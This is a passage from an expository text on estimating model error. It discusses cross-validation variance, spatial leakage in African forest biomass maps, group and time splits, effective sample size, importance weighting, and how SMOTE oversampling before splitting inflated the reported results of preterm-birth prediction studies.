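In *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (November 2026), O'Connell and Speiser derive an exact formula for the variance of cross-validation and divide that variance into two parts. Split noise is the variance from changing the random splits while keeping the dataset fixed. Sampling variance is the variance across datasets after averaging over all possible splits. In the example of 100 people, a single validation set of 20 has a variance of 0.0094, of which 0.0075 is split noise and 0.0019 is sampling variance. Repeated splitting helps so much there because split noise makes up about four-fifths of the variance.

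In K-fold cross-validation, much of the split noise is gone after one round, because every person serves as a validation point exactly once. For a fixed classifier the average is then the same whatever the partition, and only refitting leaves some split noise, which O'Connell and Speiser write as N. If one repeats the procedure R times with fresh partitions,

Var = sampling variance + N/R

Repeating cross-validation divides the split noise, N, by the number of repetitions but does not change the sampling variance. Leave-one-out has no split noise because there is only one way to split the data. In simulations with three metrics, several splitting methods and three sample sizes, the measured total variance ranged from 0.8% below to 6% above the theoretical value.

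The formula also shows that the hand calculation leaves out some of the variance by treating the classifier as fixed. Each person affects the result both as a validation point and as training data. In one of the simulations, the variance that a fixed-model formula misses was 45% of the main term. Bengio and Yves Grandvalet proved in 2004 that the held-out losses of a single K-fold run do not allow an unbiased estimate of the variance without further assumptions, so no formula is right for every learning method.

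O'Connell and Speiser (2026) find that repeating K-fold usually removes only a small part of the variance, while Eve and colleagues (2026) advise researchers to split repeatedly. The papers differ mostly because they use different baselines. Eve and colleagues compare many splits with a single one that tests a fifth of the data, so their gain includes everything that one complete round of K-fold would already recover. The rest of the difference probably comes from the learning methods. K-fold's small split noise depends on observations affecting the result mainly one at a time rather than in particular combinations. Where that fails, O'Connell and Speiser's own formula gives more noise for repetition to remove, and Eve and colleagues report their largest gains for methods whose fits change most from one training set to the next. Eve and colleagues also draw new random starting weights for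 each fit, a source of variation that O'Connell and Speiser hold fixed or average out.

Neither result narrows the brain-imaging margins. Varoquaux's margin of ±8 points for 100 samples already includes the benefit of 50 splits. A single validation set of 20 would have a margin of about ±16, so the splits halve the margin, as a validation set about four times as large would. A researcher who scanned 100 people, split them 20 times and claimed the precision of 1,100 would be counting the same people repeatedly.

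Only adding more independent people reduces the sampling variance. Varoquaux's rule of thumb for the margin of error is ±15 points for 30 samples, ±10 for 100, ±6 for 300 and ±3 for 1,000, with wider margins if the samples are correlated. Few laboratories can scan 1,000 people, so Varoquaux recommends pooling shared data. At the usual sample sizes, Varoquaux considers testing on several datasets the only sound way to show that a new method brings an improvement of two or three points, and admits to having published promising results that did not carry over to other data.

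## A forest map of central Africa: neighbours on both sides of the split

Ecologists who map forests often have tens of thousands of data points, but those points depend on one another. Aboveground biomass, the mass of the trees standing on a hectare of land, determines how much carbon a forest stores. Field crews can measure it only on small plots, so researchers fit a hypothesis that predicts biomass from satellite images and climate records, then apply it to every square kilometre. This method produced two widely used maps of the tropics. Both had good validation scores, yet in central Africa they show nearly opposite patterns of high and low biomass.

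### One model, two scores

Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020), in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, traced the contradiction to the way mapmakers split their data. They had inventories from 113 logging concessions in five countries, covering 11.8 million trees on more than 190,000 plots. They combined the plots into 59,857 one-kilometre pixels and kept 28,225 after dropping those with thin canopy, fewer than three plots, or signs of clearing or fire. They then used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict each pixel's biomass from 36 variables, nine from the MODIS satellite sensor and 27 describing climate, terrain and soil.

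The model had an R² of 0.53 under ordinary 10-fold cross-validation, which assigned pixels to folds at random. A reader would conclude that satellite and climate data explain about half of the variation in biomass. The typical error was 56.5 tonnes per hectare, or 19% of the average biomass.

The team then split the same data by location. They grouped the pixels into 44 clusters, each at most 150 km across, and held out one cluster at a time. R² fell to 0.14 and the typical error rose to 77.5 tonnes. Predicting the average of the training pixels everywhere, with no variables at all, gives an error of 82 tonnes, so the 36 variables improved on that by only about 5%. (Ploton and colleagues compute R² as a squared correlation, which ignores any constant offset in the predictions. Computed from the squared errors, as 1 − 77.5²/82², it would be about 0.11.)

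The two scores differ because neighbouring pixels resemble each other, a pattern known as spatial autocorrelation. In these data, biomass values were correlated up to about 120 km apart. A pixel held out at random almost always has training pixels close by, and their biomass is a good estimate of its own.

To see how the score depends on distance, the team held out single pixels, removed every training pixel within a given radius, and refitted the model. They did this for 1,000 pixels and 16 radii from 0 to 150 km. R² was 0.50 with no training pixels removed, about 0.15 with the nearest training pixel about 50 km away, and practically zero beyond 100 km. The clusters gave a slightly better score than that because a held-out pixel at the edge of one cluster can still be close to training pixels in the next.

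Removing a pixel's neighbours could also remove every training pixel with a similar climate, which would make the test unfair in another way. The team therefore tested only on held-out pixels whose conditions fell within the range of the remaining training data. This rules out extrapolation beyond the range of any single variable, but perhaps not extrapolation to unusual combinations of ordinary values.

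### Why the residuals looked clean

A second random forest received only the coordinates of each pixel and no information about climate, terrain or reflectance. Its scores were very similar to those of the full model at every radius. If biomass depended on climate, which varies smoothly across the region, coordinates could stand in for climate at short range, so the similar scores alone would not prove the 36 variables useless. But a model that had learned this dependence would still predict well 100 km from its training data, and the full model did not.

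Ploton and colleagues also predicted each pixel's coordinates from the environmental and satellite variables, with a typical error of about 25 km. The combination of rainfall, elevation and reflectance at a pixel is distinctive enough to identify its approximate location, so a flexible method can associate each location with the biomass measured nearby.

Analysts often check the residuals, the differences between actual and predicted values, for spatial autocorrelation, because a spatial pattern suggests that the model lacks an important variable. The residuals from random cross-validation had no such pattern, so this check did not reveal the problem.

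To see why, suppose that half of the variance in biomass lies between patches 50 km across, and the other half is patternless variation between pixels within a patch. A hypothesis that in effect predicts the average of a patch's training pixels will have an R² of about 0.5 on randomly held-out pixels. Its residuals contain only the patternless half, so the check finds nothing. In a patch without training pixels, the hypothesis has no average to use, so R² drops to about zero and the patch's residuals are all shifted in the same direction. Residuals from a random split can't reveal this, because every patch then has training pixels.

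The same weakness may affect other published maps. A global map of soil nematodes (tiny worms) had an R² of 0.86 under random cross-validation, and Ploton and colleagues reached 0.80 on the same data using only coordinates. They claim that the earlier biomass maps would be no better than interpolation between the measured points, not that the maps are wrong. They could not test this directly because the mapmakers had not released their reference data. Other ways of using the satellite signal might work better than the ten-year averages in this model.

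### Splitting by group

Random splitting caused leakage, which biased the forest model's E_v downwards. The squared error under the random split was about half that under the spatial split.

The remedy, for maps and many other kinds of data, is to keep dependent points on the same side of the split. In *Experimental design for bathymetry editing*, Alafate, Freund and colleagues (2020) trained boosted decision trees to flag bad depth readings from ships' echo sounders, using data from a collection of more than 400 million measurements. When they split individual measurements at random, the test AUC was an almost perfect 0.9975, but the classifier did much worse on cruises absent from the training data.

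The human editors' labels for the readings came in long runs of "good" or "bad", so a test reading usually had the same label as the training readings just before and after it. Shuffling did not help, because the time of day, latitude or longitude was enough to place a reading within its run. The team then assigned whole cruises, or stretches of 100,000 readings (roughly 2,500 km of travel), to either the training set or the test set. The AUC fell significantly, and the lower figure was a better guide to performance on new cruises.

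The right size for the groups depends on the intended use. The sea-floor data came from 17 organisations, and some classifiers trained on one organisation's readings had an AUC of 0.5 or less on another's. A split by cruise would not reveal this if every organisation had cruises on both sides. Estimating the error for a new organisation requires holding out whole organisations.

In medicine, the natural group is the patient. Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, argue that the relation between training and validation data should mimic the relation between training data and clinical use. If a program will diagnose people it has no earlier records of, all of a person's records should be in either the training set or the validation set. M. A. Little, who reviewed the article, explains in *Using and understanding cross-validation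 strategies* that a complex predictor can otherwise learn to identify people, and thereby predict their diagnoses, without learning anything about the disease. By the same principle, if each user will first calibrate a wearable device with personal data, the training set should include earlier records of the users in the validation set.

### How many independent points a validation set is worth

Splitting by group removes the leakage, but the held-out points still depend on each other, which makes E_v less precise. The formula for the effective sample size changes because only points in the same group are correlated.

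Take a validation set of n records that come in groups of m, for example m records from each patient. Suppose the loss on each record has variance s², the losses on two records of the same patient have correlation ρ, and different patients are independent. The variance of the summed losses is the sum of all their variances and covariances. The n variances contribute ns². Each record has m − 1 partners in its group, so there are n(m − 1) ordered pairs, each with covariance ρs². Dividing the total by n² gives the variance of the average:

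Var(E_v) = (s²/n)·(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Independent points would give s²/n, so the effective sample size is

n_eff = n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For 1,000 records from 100 patients with ρ = 0.5, the denominator is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the effective sample size is about 182. An error rate of 20% would have a 95% margin of about ±2.5 percentage points if the records were independent, but its actual margin is ±5.8.

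Collecting more records from the same 100 patients hardly helps, because as m grows, n_eff approaches the number of patients divided by ρ, here 200. At ρ = 1, n_eff is 100 however many records each patient has, and at ρ = 0 it is 1,000, the total number of records.

Survey researchers call the factor 1 + (m − 1)ρ the design effect, and they use it to decide how many people to recruit at each site. In a study of adults with diabetes in Vermont, *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices*, laboratory data were cheap once a practice had joined, so the researchers collected them from about 121 patients per practice. Interviews were expensive, so they interviewed only about 14.5 patients per practice. If ρ were 0.05, the 121 patients would be equivalent to about 17 independent ones and the 14.5 to about 9, so sampling eight times as many patients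 would provide only about twice as much information.

*Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in primary care patients with type 2 diabetes* defines the correlation ρ as the variance between groups divided by the total variance. For a validation error, the relevant variance is that of the losses. Two records of one patient may have nearly the same label but weakly correlated losses if the hypothesis predicts well what the records have in common. A correlation estimated from the labels can therefore understate the effective sample size.

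In the forest data, large groups could severely reduce the effective sample size. If the 28,225 pixels were spread evenly over the 44 clusters, each would hold about 641. With a correlation of only 0.1 between losses in the same cluster, the effective sample size would be about 430, and an error bar that treats the pixels as independent would be eight times too narrow.

If an analyst splits the 1,000 medical records by patient and holds out 20 patients, the validation set has 200 records but an effective sample size of only 36. E_v is then free of leakage from shared patients, but it may easily differ from the risk by ten percentage points or more.

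### Splitting by time

Successive points in a time series are neighbours too. *Non i.i.d. data*, a lesson for users of the Python library scikit-learn, predicts Chevron's share price from the same-day prices of four other energy companies. It uses a single decision tree, which is expected to overfit.

With shuffled days, cross-validation gives an average R² of 0.95, and one further shuffled split gives 0.82. When the tree is trained on the first 75% of the days and tested on the rest, R² is −2.22, which means its squared error is 3.22 times that of predicting the average price of the test period. After shuffling, most test days fall right next to a training day, so a tree that has memorised the training prices can repeat one of them and be nearly right.

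Leakage probably accounts for only part of the drop. A decision tree can only predict averages of its training labels, so it can't predict prices outside their earlier range. The ordered split removes neighbouring days from the training set, but it also tests the tree on a later period, which is likely to include prices outside that range.

Holding out one quarter at a time, with both earlier and later quarters for training, gives an average of −0.95. Training only on days before the test period gives an average of −1.50. In both cases, the results vary widely from fold to fold. The quarterly split is reasonable for filling gaps in a historical record, but a forecaster needs the strictly ordered split because later prices aren't available when making a forecast.

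### The dispute over spatial splits

Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, argue against favouring validation points far from the training data, even if random splits are too easy. In their view, a map's user wants to know the average error over all its pixels. Many of those pixels lie close to training pixels, where predictions are better, so a validation method that leaves them out does not measure the map's average error.

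They tested this on a 928 by 1,642 km rectangle in the Amazon basin. They treated an existing biomass map as the truth, so they could compute the actual error of any prediction. They drew 500 training pixels, fitted a random forest with 28 variables, and compared several estimates of its error with its actual error. They repeated this 500 times for each of three ways of placing the training pixels.

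Random cross-validation was nearly unbiased when the training pixels were on a regular grid or scattered at random, but it underestimated the error when they were clustered. In all three designs, splitting the pixels into spatial clusters overestimated the error, and removing the neighbours around each held-out pixel overestimated it severely.

The distances explain much of this. Wadoux and colleagues followed Ploton and colleagues in setting the exclusion radius slightly above the range of autocorrelation, which in the Amazon data meant 350 km. Around a pixel in the middle of the rectangle, a circle of that radius covers a quarter of the study area. But with 500 pixels sampled at random over the rectangle, a location on the map is on average only about 28 km from the nearest sample. The validation therefore tested predictions over much longer distances than the map mostly needed.

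The two sides also use the word "independent" differently. For Ploton and colleagues, two pixels are independent if their biomass values are uncorrelated, which requires distance between them. For Wadoux and colleagues, independence depends on how the locations are selected. When validation pixels are chosen at random from the whole map, each choice is independent of the others and of the training set, even if a chosen pixel lies beside a training pixel. The average loss on such a sample is an unbiased estimate of the map's error, with no assumption about autocorrelation. In the Amazon experiment, separate random samples of 500 pixels gave unbiased estimates that varied little.

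This argument is correct, but it does not justify the figure of 0.53. The African inventories come from logging concessions, which form dense clusters with large unsampled areas between them, and Wadoux and colleagues themselves found random cross-validation too optimistic for clustered data. They also object that Ploton and colleagues never examined how strongly biomass is related to the predictors, but the comparison with the coordinates-only model is evidence about that relationship, and the Amazon experiment does not contradict its result.

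The accuracy of the African map depends on how far its pixels are from the training data, so neither the R² of 0.53 nor the R² of 0.14 applies to the whole map. Suppose the typical error is 56.5 tonnes for the 40% of pixels closest to the training data and 82 tonnes for the other 60%. The average squared error is then 0.4 × 56.5² + 0.6 × 82², or about 5,300, which corresponds to a typical error of 73 tonnes and an R² of about 0.21. With other shares, the R² could be anywhere between 0.14 and 0.53.

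Meyer and Pebesma (2022), in *Machine learning-based global maps of ecological variables*, similarly advise making the validation tasks resemble the prediction tasks, whatever distances that requires. They also doubt that anyone will collect a random sample of soil or worms from the world's whole land surface, so the unbiased method is often unavailable. Existing collections are concentrated in the most studied parts of Europe and North America.

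One way to follow the advice is nearest-neighbour distance matching. The analyst first measures how far each pixel of the planned map is from its nearest training point. As *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) describes it, the procedure then holds out one point at a time and removes some of its neighbours from training, so that the distances between held-out and training points have the same distribution as those measured on the map. When the data are randomly scattered, it removes almost nothing and the result is close to ordinary cross-validation, but when they are clustered, it creates large gaps between the held-out and training points.

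In *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling*, Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026) repeated the Amazon experiment with a K-fold version of this method. They used four arrangements of training points: random, missing from some areas, clustered, and confined to a different region from the one to be mapped. Distance matching gave reliable estimates in the first three, while random and spatial splits each suited only some arrangements. Wadoux and colleagues had seen a dilemma in spatial validation, because separating the points forces the model to extrapolate. Linnenbrink and colleagues reply that this does no harm where the map requires the same degree of extrapolation.

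In the fourth arrangement, every form of cross-validation, including distance matching, underestimated the error. A new region may contain conditions absent from the training data, and no way of splitting that data can reproduce them. Linnenbrink and colleagues recommend restricting both the map and its stated accuracy to an "area of applicability", where the predictor values are no further from the training data than those tested in cross-validation. This restriction brought the estimates closer to the actual errors. It also makes random cross-validation less attractive, because its good scores then apply to a much smaller area.

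Many applied researchers still choose block sizes by the range of autocorrelation. *Comparing statistical learning models in wastewater-based epidemiology* (2026), a study of norovirus at 152 sewage treatment sites, does so, citing Ploton and colleagues. Such blocks may be too severe a test if the aim is to predict concentrations between existing sites. They could also change which method ranks best, because they can favour a method that extrapolates well over one that interpolates well.

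### Reweighting the validation errors

Instead of changing the split, one can keep the validation points and change how much each counts. Let p_train be the distribution of features in the available data, from which both training and validation points come, and p_target the distribution where the hypothesis will be used. Write ℓ(x) for the expected loss at features x. Then

R_target = ∫ p_target(x)·ℓ(x) dx = ∫ p_train(x)·[p_target(x)/p_train(x)]·ℓ(x) dx = E_train[w(x)·loss]

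with w(x) = p_target(x)/p_train(x). A validation point from conditions that are twice as common in the target as in the data counts double.

In *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007) proved that leave-one-out cross-validation with these weights gives an unbiased estimate of the target risk for a training set one point smaller. The proof holds for any loss function and any learning method.

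Suppose a validation set has 80 lowland pixels with an average squared error of 2 and 20 highland pixels with an average of 7, while the map is half lowland and half highland. The plain average is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 7 = 3. Each pixel's weight is its terrain's share of the map divided by its share of the validation set, which is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for lowland and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for highland. The weighted average is (80 × 0.625 × 2 + 20 × 2.5 × 7)/100 = 4.5, the correct figure for this map.

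Weighting makes the estimate less precise because it now relies heavily on 20 pixels. If the losses are independent and equally variable, the effective sample size of a weighted average is (Σw)²/Σw², which is 64 here instead of 100. If the sample had only two highland pixels, each would have a weight of 25 and the effective sample size would be about 8. If it had none, no weighting could correct the estimate. It would be 2, the lowland error, and the mistake would not be visible in the calculation. The method therefore needs overlap, meaning that p_train must be above zero wherever p_target is.

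The formula also requires p(y|x) to be the same in both distributions, as under covariate shift, because it uses one function ℓ(x) for both. Suppose the target highlands have denser wood, so the same satellite reading corresponds to more biomass and the squared error there is 12 instead of 7. The true risk is then 7, but the weighted estimate is still 4.5.

Sugiyama and colleagues showed the benefit by fitting a straight line to a curve in a problem with one feature. Most of the 150 training points lay to the left of the region of interest. The fit could treat all the points equally or favour those near that region, and they used cross-validation to choose how strongly to favour them. Over 1,000 repetitions, ordinary cross-validation gave an average test error of 0.356, while the weighted version gave 0.077, close to the best achievable value of 0.069. The weighted version did this well even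 though the overlap was so thin that, by the formula above, the 150 points were worth only about ten.

### Weighting by distance as well as conditions

Weighting the training examples by their features alone is not enough for maps. The forest model predicted well near its training pixels and poorly far away, even where climate and reflectance were within the range of the training data. The relation between features and biomass changed from one patch to the next, so the assumption of an unchanged p(y|x) failed.

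*Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction* (Brenning and Suesse, 2026) addresses this by describing each prediction task by its features and its distance from the nearest training point. Its method, target-weighted cross-validation, creates validation tasks at many distances by holding out points and removing neighbours within varying radii. It sorts the tasks into classes by distance and by each chosen feature, for example five classes of elevation, and calculates the share of the map's pixels in each class. It then weights the validation tasks so that their shares match the map's. Matching a few shares is more stable than estimating a ratio of densities over many features, but it does not guarantee that combinations of classes also match.

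Removing neighbours can produce the long distances that the original data lack, but not environments that were never sampled. If no station is above 2,000 metres, the model can't be validated there, whatever the radius.

Brenning and Suesse tested the method on simulated landscapes where the noise variance increased fourfold from west to east. They drew 200 observations at random, in ten clusters, or preferentially towards one end of this gradient, and repeated each simulation 100 times with two prediction methods. Random cross-validation gave error estimates that were too optimistic for the clustered and preferential samples. Holding out whole blocks tended to give estimates that were too pessimistic. Distance matching, and weighting by distance alone, removed the bias for clustered samples but not for preferential ones, where the observations were also unrepresentative of the landscape's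 noise. Only target weighting and importance weighting, both applied to tasks with neighbours removed, were nearly unbiased in all three designs.

These simulations favoured the method because its basic version balanced distance and the west–east gradient, exactly the variables that determined the noise. In practice, nobody can be sure of having chosen the right features. A version that also balanced two irrelevant variables did about as well on average, but its weights were more uneven. With the finest classes, the effective sample size for the clustered and preferential samples fell to 13–19% of the number of validation tasks.

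In a real application, the correction went in the opposite direction from the forest case. Brenning and Suesse mapped nitrogen dioxide, an air pollutant, across Germany from 503 monitoring stations. Half of the stations are in the most densely populated 2% of the country, where a linear model left three times as much variance unexplained as in rural areas. Ordinary validation, whether random or spatial, therefore mostly tested the difficult urban predictions, although most of the map is rural. Target and importance weighting typically lowered the estimated error by 15–35%.

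After weighting, the 503 stations had an effective sample size of 63, because a small number of them had to represent most of Germany. The lower error is plausible given how little the rural measurements vary, but no one knows the true pollution at the unmeasured places. Checking the estimate would take new measurements at randomly chosen locations, most of them in the countryside.

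## Predicting preterm birth: data augmentation before and after the split

In a group of studies on preterm birth, researchers added synthetic records to a medical dataset before splitting it. They introduced the similarity between records themselves, whereas neighbouring forest pixels were already similar because the same forest covered them.

A birth is preterm if it comes before 37 completed weeks of pregnancy, and doctors cannot yet predict it well. Electrohysterography, which measures the electrical activity of the uterus through electrodes on the abdomen, might help. In 2008 the PhysioNet archive released 300 such recordings from a hospital in Ljubljana, each about half an hour long and from a different pregnancy. Of these pregnancies, 262 went to term and 38 ended preterm.

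Preterm cases are so rare in the data that a classifier can be right 87% of the time by predicting a term birth for everybody. In *Prediction of Preterm Deliveries from EHG Signals Using Machine Learning*, Fergus, Cheung and colleagues (2013) first trained nine classifiers on the original data. Eight of the nine detected none of the preterm cases in the test set, and no AUC was higher than 61%. They then added 224 synthetic preterm records to balance the two classes, and the best AUC rose to 89%. With clinical information such as age and smoking, it reached 95%. They took this as a strong case for oversampling, which means enlarging the rarer class.

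Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues (2020), in *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data*, found 24 machine-learning studies of this dataset and considered the evaluation sound in only three. Eight used only a subset of the recordings. Two cut the recordings into segments, which can put pieces of the same recording on both sides of a random split. The other eleven, including the one by Fergus and colleagues, appeared to have oversampled before splitting.

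### How a synthetic record crosses the split

The usual method is SMOTE, the synthetic minority over-sampling technique. It picks a preterm record x, finds the preterm records nearest to it, chooses one of these at random and places a new record somewhere on the line between the two:

x_new = x + λ(x_neighbour − x)

Here λ is a random number between 0 and 1. The new record also gets the label "preterm".

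Suppose record A has the feature values (2, 1) and its neighbour B has (4, 5). With λ = 0.25, the synthetic record C is (2.5, 2). If the software then splits the records at random, A may land in the validation set while B and C land in the training set. Because C is three-quarters A, it lies only 1.1 units from A, whereas B lies 4.5 units away. A classifier that looks up the most similar training record will probably find C and label A correctly, whether or not the electrical activity of the uterus is related to preterm birth.

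Each held-out original record is almost certain to have at least one synthetic offspring in the training set. Each of the 224 synthetic records has two parents among the 38 originals, so an original has about 12 offspring on average. If a random fifth of the data goes into the validation set, the chance that all 12 offspring of a held-out original go there too is 0.2¹², or about four in a billion.

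Augmenting before the split also changes the validation set. Of the 262 preterm records in the balanced dataset, 85% are synthetic, and most of the records they were generated from are in the training set. No synthetic records were generated from term records, so a classifier can score well by recognising where records cluster.

Vandewiele and colleagues demonstrated this with data whose features had no relation to the labels. They generated 10,000 points with five random features and labelled a random 10% of the points positive. The AUC on held-out points was 0.49 without oversampling, 0.48 with SMOTE applied after the split, and 0.95 with SMOTE applied before the split.

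### Reproducing the eleven studies

The team then re-implemented all eleven studies, filling in missing details as optimistically as possible. Seven of the studies had reported an AUC (here in per cent):

| Classifier | Oversampling method | Originally reported | Reproduced, oversampling before the split | Reproduced, oversampling after the split | Reproduced, no oversampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
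| Support vector machine | SMOTE | 92.0 | 96.6 | 60.8 | 49.5 |
| AdaBoost | SMOTE | 98.6 | 96.1 | 57.4 | 46.4 |
| Random forest | SMOTE | 94.0 | 96.4 | 47.0 | 43.8 |
| Support vector machine | ADASYN | 99.0 | 99.1 | 54.3 | 50.8 |
| Neural network | SMOTE | 94.0 | 95.6 | 50.7 | 49.1 |
| Quadratic discriminant analysis | ADASYN | 99.4 | 99.3 | 62.4 | 57.5 |
| Random forest | ADASYN | 88.8 | 91.7 | 51.9 | 48.4 |

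ADASYN is a variant of SMOTE that makes more synthetic records where the rarer class is harder to learn. In the last row, the reported AUC and the AUC reproduced with oversampling before the split are only for recordings from early in pregnancy. The other four studies reported accuracies between 83% and 97%. Vandewiele and colleagues could also approximate these by oversampling before the split, but when they oversampled after it, the same methods had AUCs of only 47% to 57%.

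A reproduction is indirect evidence, because the original programs might have differed in some way that mattered. Fazekas and Kovács (2023), in *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems*, checked one of the eleven studies by arithmetic alone. It had reported an accuracy of 94.47%, a sensitivity (the share of preterm cases detected) of 91.39% and a specificity (the share of term cases recognised) of 97.33%. Accuracy is the average of the other two, weighted by the shares of preterm and term cases. If q is the share of preterm cases among those tested, then

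0.9447 = 0.9139·q + 0.9733·(1 − q)

which gives q = 0.48. In the real dataset the share is 38/300, or 0.13. The study had mentioned oversampling to 244 preterm records, and 244/(244 + 262) is 0.48.

This calculation ignores the averaging over five folds, which could change the numbers. Fazekas and Kovács therefore checked all 918 ways of distributing the 38 preterm and 262 term records over five folds, and none could produce the three scores. They did find a distribution that could produce them when they used 244 preterm records instead of 38. Kovács was also an author of the reproduction study, but the arithmetic does not depend on that study's code.

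The paper by Fergus and colleagues contains a similar clue. Its sensitivities after balancing include 0.8653, 0.9230 and 0.8269, which correspond to 45, 48 and 43 out of 52, so the test set seems to have held 52 preterm cases, though only 38 women in the whole dataset gave birth preterm.

Splitting before oversampling does not prevent leakage by other routes. *Combination of Feature Selection and Resampling Methods to Predict Preterm Birth* (Nieto-del-Amor, Prats-Boluda and colleagues, 2022) used 326 recordings, 51 of them preterm, and oversampled only after splitting. With all 227 features, the AUC was about 52%. It rose to 94.5%, the paper's main result, after a genetic algorithm (a search that repeatedly recombines the best candidates so far) selected 58 of the features.

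The search rated each set of features by its average score on the validation parts of 200 random splits. As the team describe the procedure, the test parts came from the same 200 splits. A record used for testing in about 40 splits would have been used for fitting or validation in the other 160, so it would have influenced which features were selected. The 94.5% that the team regard as a realistic estimate for new patients is therefore probably too high, but finding out by how much would require repeating the whole search inside each training set.

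### What synthetic records do inside the training set

The sound procedure is to split the data first, generate synthetic records from the training records alone, and leave the validation set unchanged. In cross-validation, the synthetic records must be generated again for each fold. They then contain no information about held-out patients. They also add no new information about preterm birth, so any benefit must come from changing how the method uses the existing records.

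Oversampling is a deliberate label shift, because it changes the proportions of the classes. The classifier can no longer do well by ignoring preterm cases, but its probabilities apply to a population in which half of all births are preterm. If the synthetic records are otherwise typical of the preterm class, multiplying the predicted odds of preterm birth by 38/262 corrects for this. A predicted probability of 50% then becomes 12.7%. The problem does not show up in the AUC, which depends only on how the classifier ranks the cases.

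Synthetic records also make the fit smoother, because they fill the gaps between original records and make the classifier less dependent on any one of them. The effect is easiest to calculate for a linear hypothesis and copies with random noise added to their features. As the brain-imaging section showed, noise of variance α adds α‖w‖² to the expected squared error, so fitting the hypothesis to very many noisy copies amounts to ridge regression, which shrinks the weights.

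If a single feature has an average square of 1 and ordinary regression gives it a weight of 2, the penalised fit minimises (w − 2)² + αw², which gives a weight of 2/(1 + α), or 1.54 for α = 0.3. The smaller weight reacts less to chance patterns in the training data, but it is biased if the true weight is 2. With a label noise variance of 4 and five training points, the penalty reduces the expected squared error of the weight from 0.80 to 0.69. With 100 training points, it raises the error from 0.04 to 0.24, because there was little chance variation left to reduce.

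The equality with ridge regression requires many copies. In *Data Augmentation in the Underparameterized and Overparameterized Regimes*, Huang, Orbanz and Austern (2022) studied a limited number of copies. They found that in regression without a penalty, the risk grows without bound as the number of features approaches the number of training points, including copies. They also give a ridge regression example in which augmentation makes the estimated weights more variable, so augmentation doesn't always act as a regulariser.

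On the preterm data, correct oversampling raised the AUC in all eleven reproductions, by 1.6 to 11.2 percentage points and typically about 3.5. Vandewiele and colleagues compare this with an earlier test of the same techniques on 104 imbalanced datasets, where average improvements were 4–10%. Tuning the number of synthetic records raised the AUC by up to six points, and the highest AUC, reached with the best of 19 oversampling methods, was 65.3%.

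Even these gains are uncertain. With 38 preterm cases, the AUC of a classifier that guesses at random has a standard deviation of about five points. The eleven reproductions also all used the same women, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The best of several thousand individual features had an AUC of 69%, but the best of 3,000 independent, uninformative features would typically be about 18 points away from 50% by chance. This comparison is rough because the real features are correlated, but it gives little reason to expect that better processing of these 300 recordings would achieve the published scores.

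### Synthetic copies in the validation set

Jung suggests data augmentation as one way to enlarge a validation set that is too small. Suppose an analyst replaces each of the 20 original points in a validation set with ten slightly altered copies. A hypothesis that is wrong about an original will usually be wrong about its copies too, so assume a correlation of 0.9 between the losses on copies of the same point. By the formula for grouped data, the effective sample size is 200/(1 + 9 × 0.9), or about 22.

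For an error rate of 25%, the 95% margin was ±19 percentage points with the 20 originals and is ±18 with the 200 copies. An analyst who treats the copies as independent would report ±6. Making a thousand copies of each point would not help, because the effective sample size can never exceed 20/0.9, or about 22.

The copies can even make the estimate less precise. In this example, the variance of the average loss is 0.91 times that for the originals alone if losses on altered points vary no more than losses on unaltered ones. If the variance of the losses on altered points is more than about 10% higher, the 20 originals alone give a more precise estimate. Huang and colleagues analyse averages such as the empirical risk more generally and also find that the benefit depends on whether the transformations make the data more variable.

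Augmentation also introduces bias when the altered points follow a different distribution from the new data. In the linear example, noise of variance α raises the expected validation error by α‖w‖², and collecting more original points does not remove this excess. The excess can change which hypothesis is selected. Suppose one hypothesis has a risk of 4.2 and ‖w‖² = 10, and another has a risk of 4.5 and ‖w‖² = 2. With α = 0.1, their expected errors on the noisy validation points are 5.2 and 4.7, so the analyst would choose the second hypothesis even though its risk is higher.

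SMOTE has the opposite error, because it places each synthetic patient between two real ones, making its feature values less extreme. If the two real patients were independent draws with variance v in some feature, the synthetic patient would have a variance of (1/3 + 1/3)v, or two-thirds of the original. Nearest neighbours are more alike than random pairs, so the actual reduction is smaller, but synthetic patients will still tend to be closer to the average than real ones.

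Altered validation points are useful for a different purpose, which is to test how a hypothesis copes with a particular change. Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2025), in *To Augment or Not to Augment?*, trained a network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and tested it on upright digits and on digits turned by random multiples of 90 degrees. Its accuracy was 98.8% on the first and 40.7% on the second. For ModelNet40, a collection of three-dimensional shapes, random rotation lowered the accuracy from 78.1% to 16.9%. Neither of the lower figures estimates the risk on data like the original collection. They show what would happen if objects arrived in arbitrary positions. (For the digits, part of the drop is unavoidable, since an upside-down 6 looks like a 9.)

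The high correlation between copies makes them nearly worthless for estimating the risk, but it helps when measuring how an alteration affects the loss. If the losses on an original and its altered version each have variance s² and a correlation of 0.9, their difference has a variance of only 0.2s². With 20 originals, the standard error of the average difference is 0.10s, against 0.22s for the average loss itself. We can therefore measure the effect of an alteration more precisely than the error rate when the validation set is small.

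Sometimes augmentation imitates variation that the developers expect in use. *A Laplacian Pyramid Based Generative H&E Stain Augmentation Network* (2023), a study of tissue slides whose colours differ between hospitals, applied artificial colour changes to the validation images as well as the training images, because the validation data showed too few of the colours that occur in practice. Such a validation set may represent other hospitals better than the unaltered one, but only as far as the artificial colours resemble those in their slides, and it contains no additional tissue.

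### Imitating an expected shift: the colour of tumour slides

Pathologists stain tissue before viewing it under a microscope, usually with hematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which turns much of the rest pink. Laboratories use different reagents, procedures and scanners. In an illustration from *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026), tissue images from one Dutch hospital are markedly more purple than those from another.

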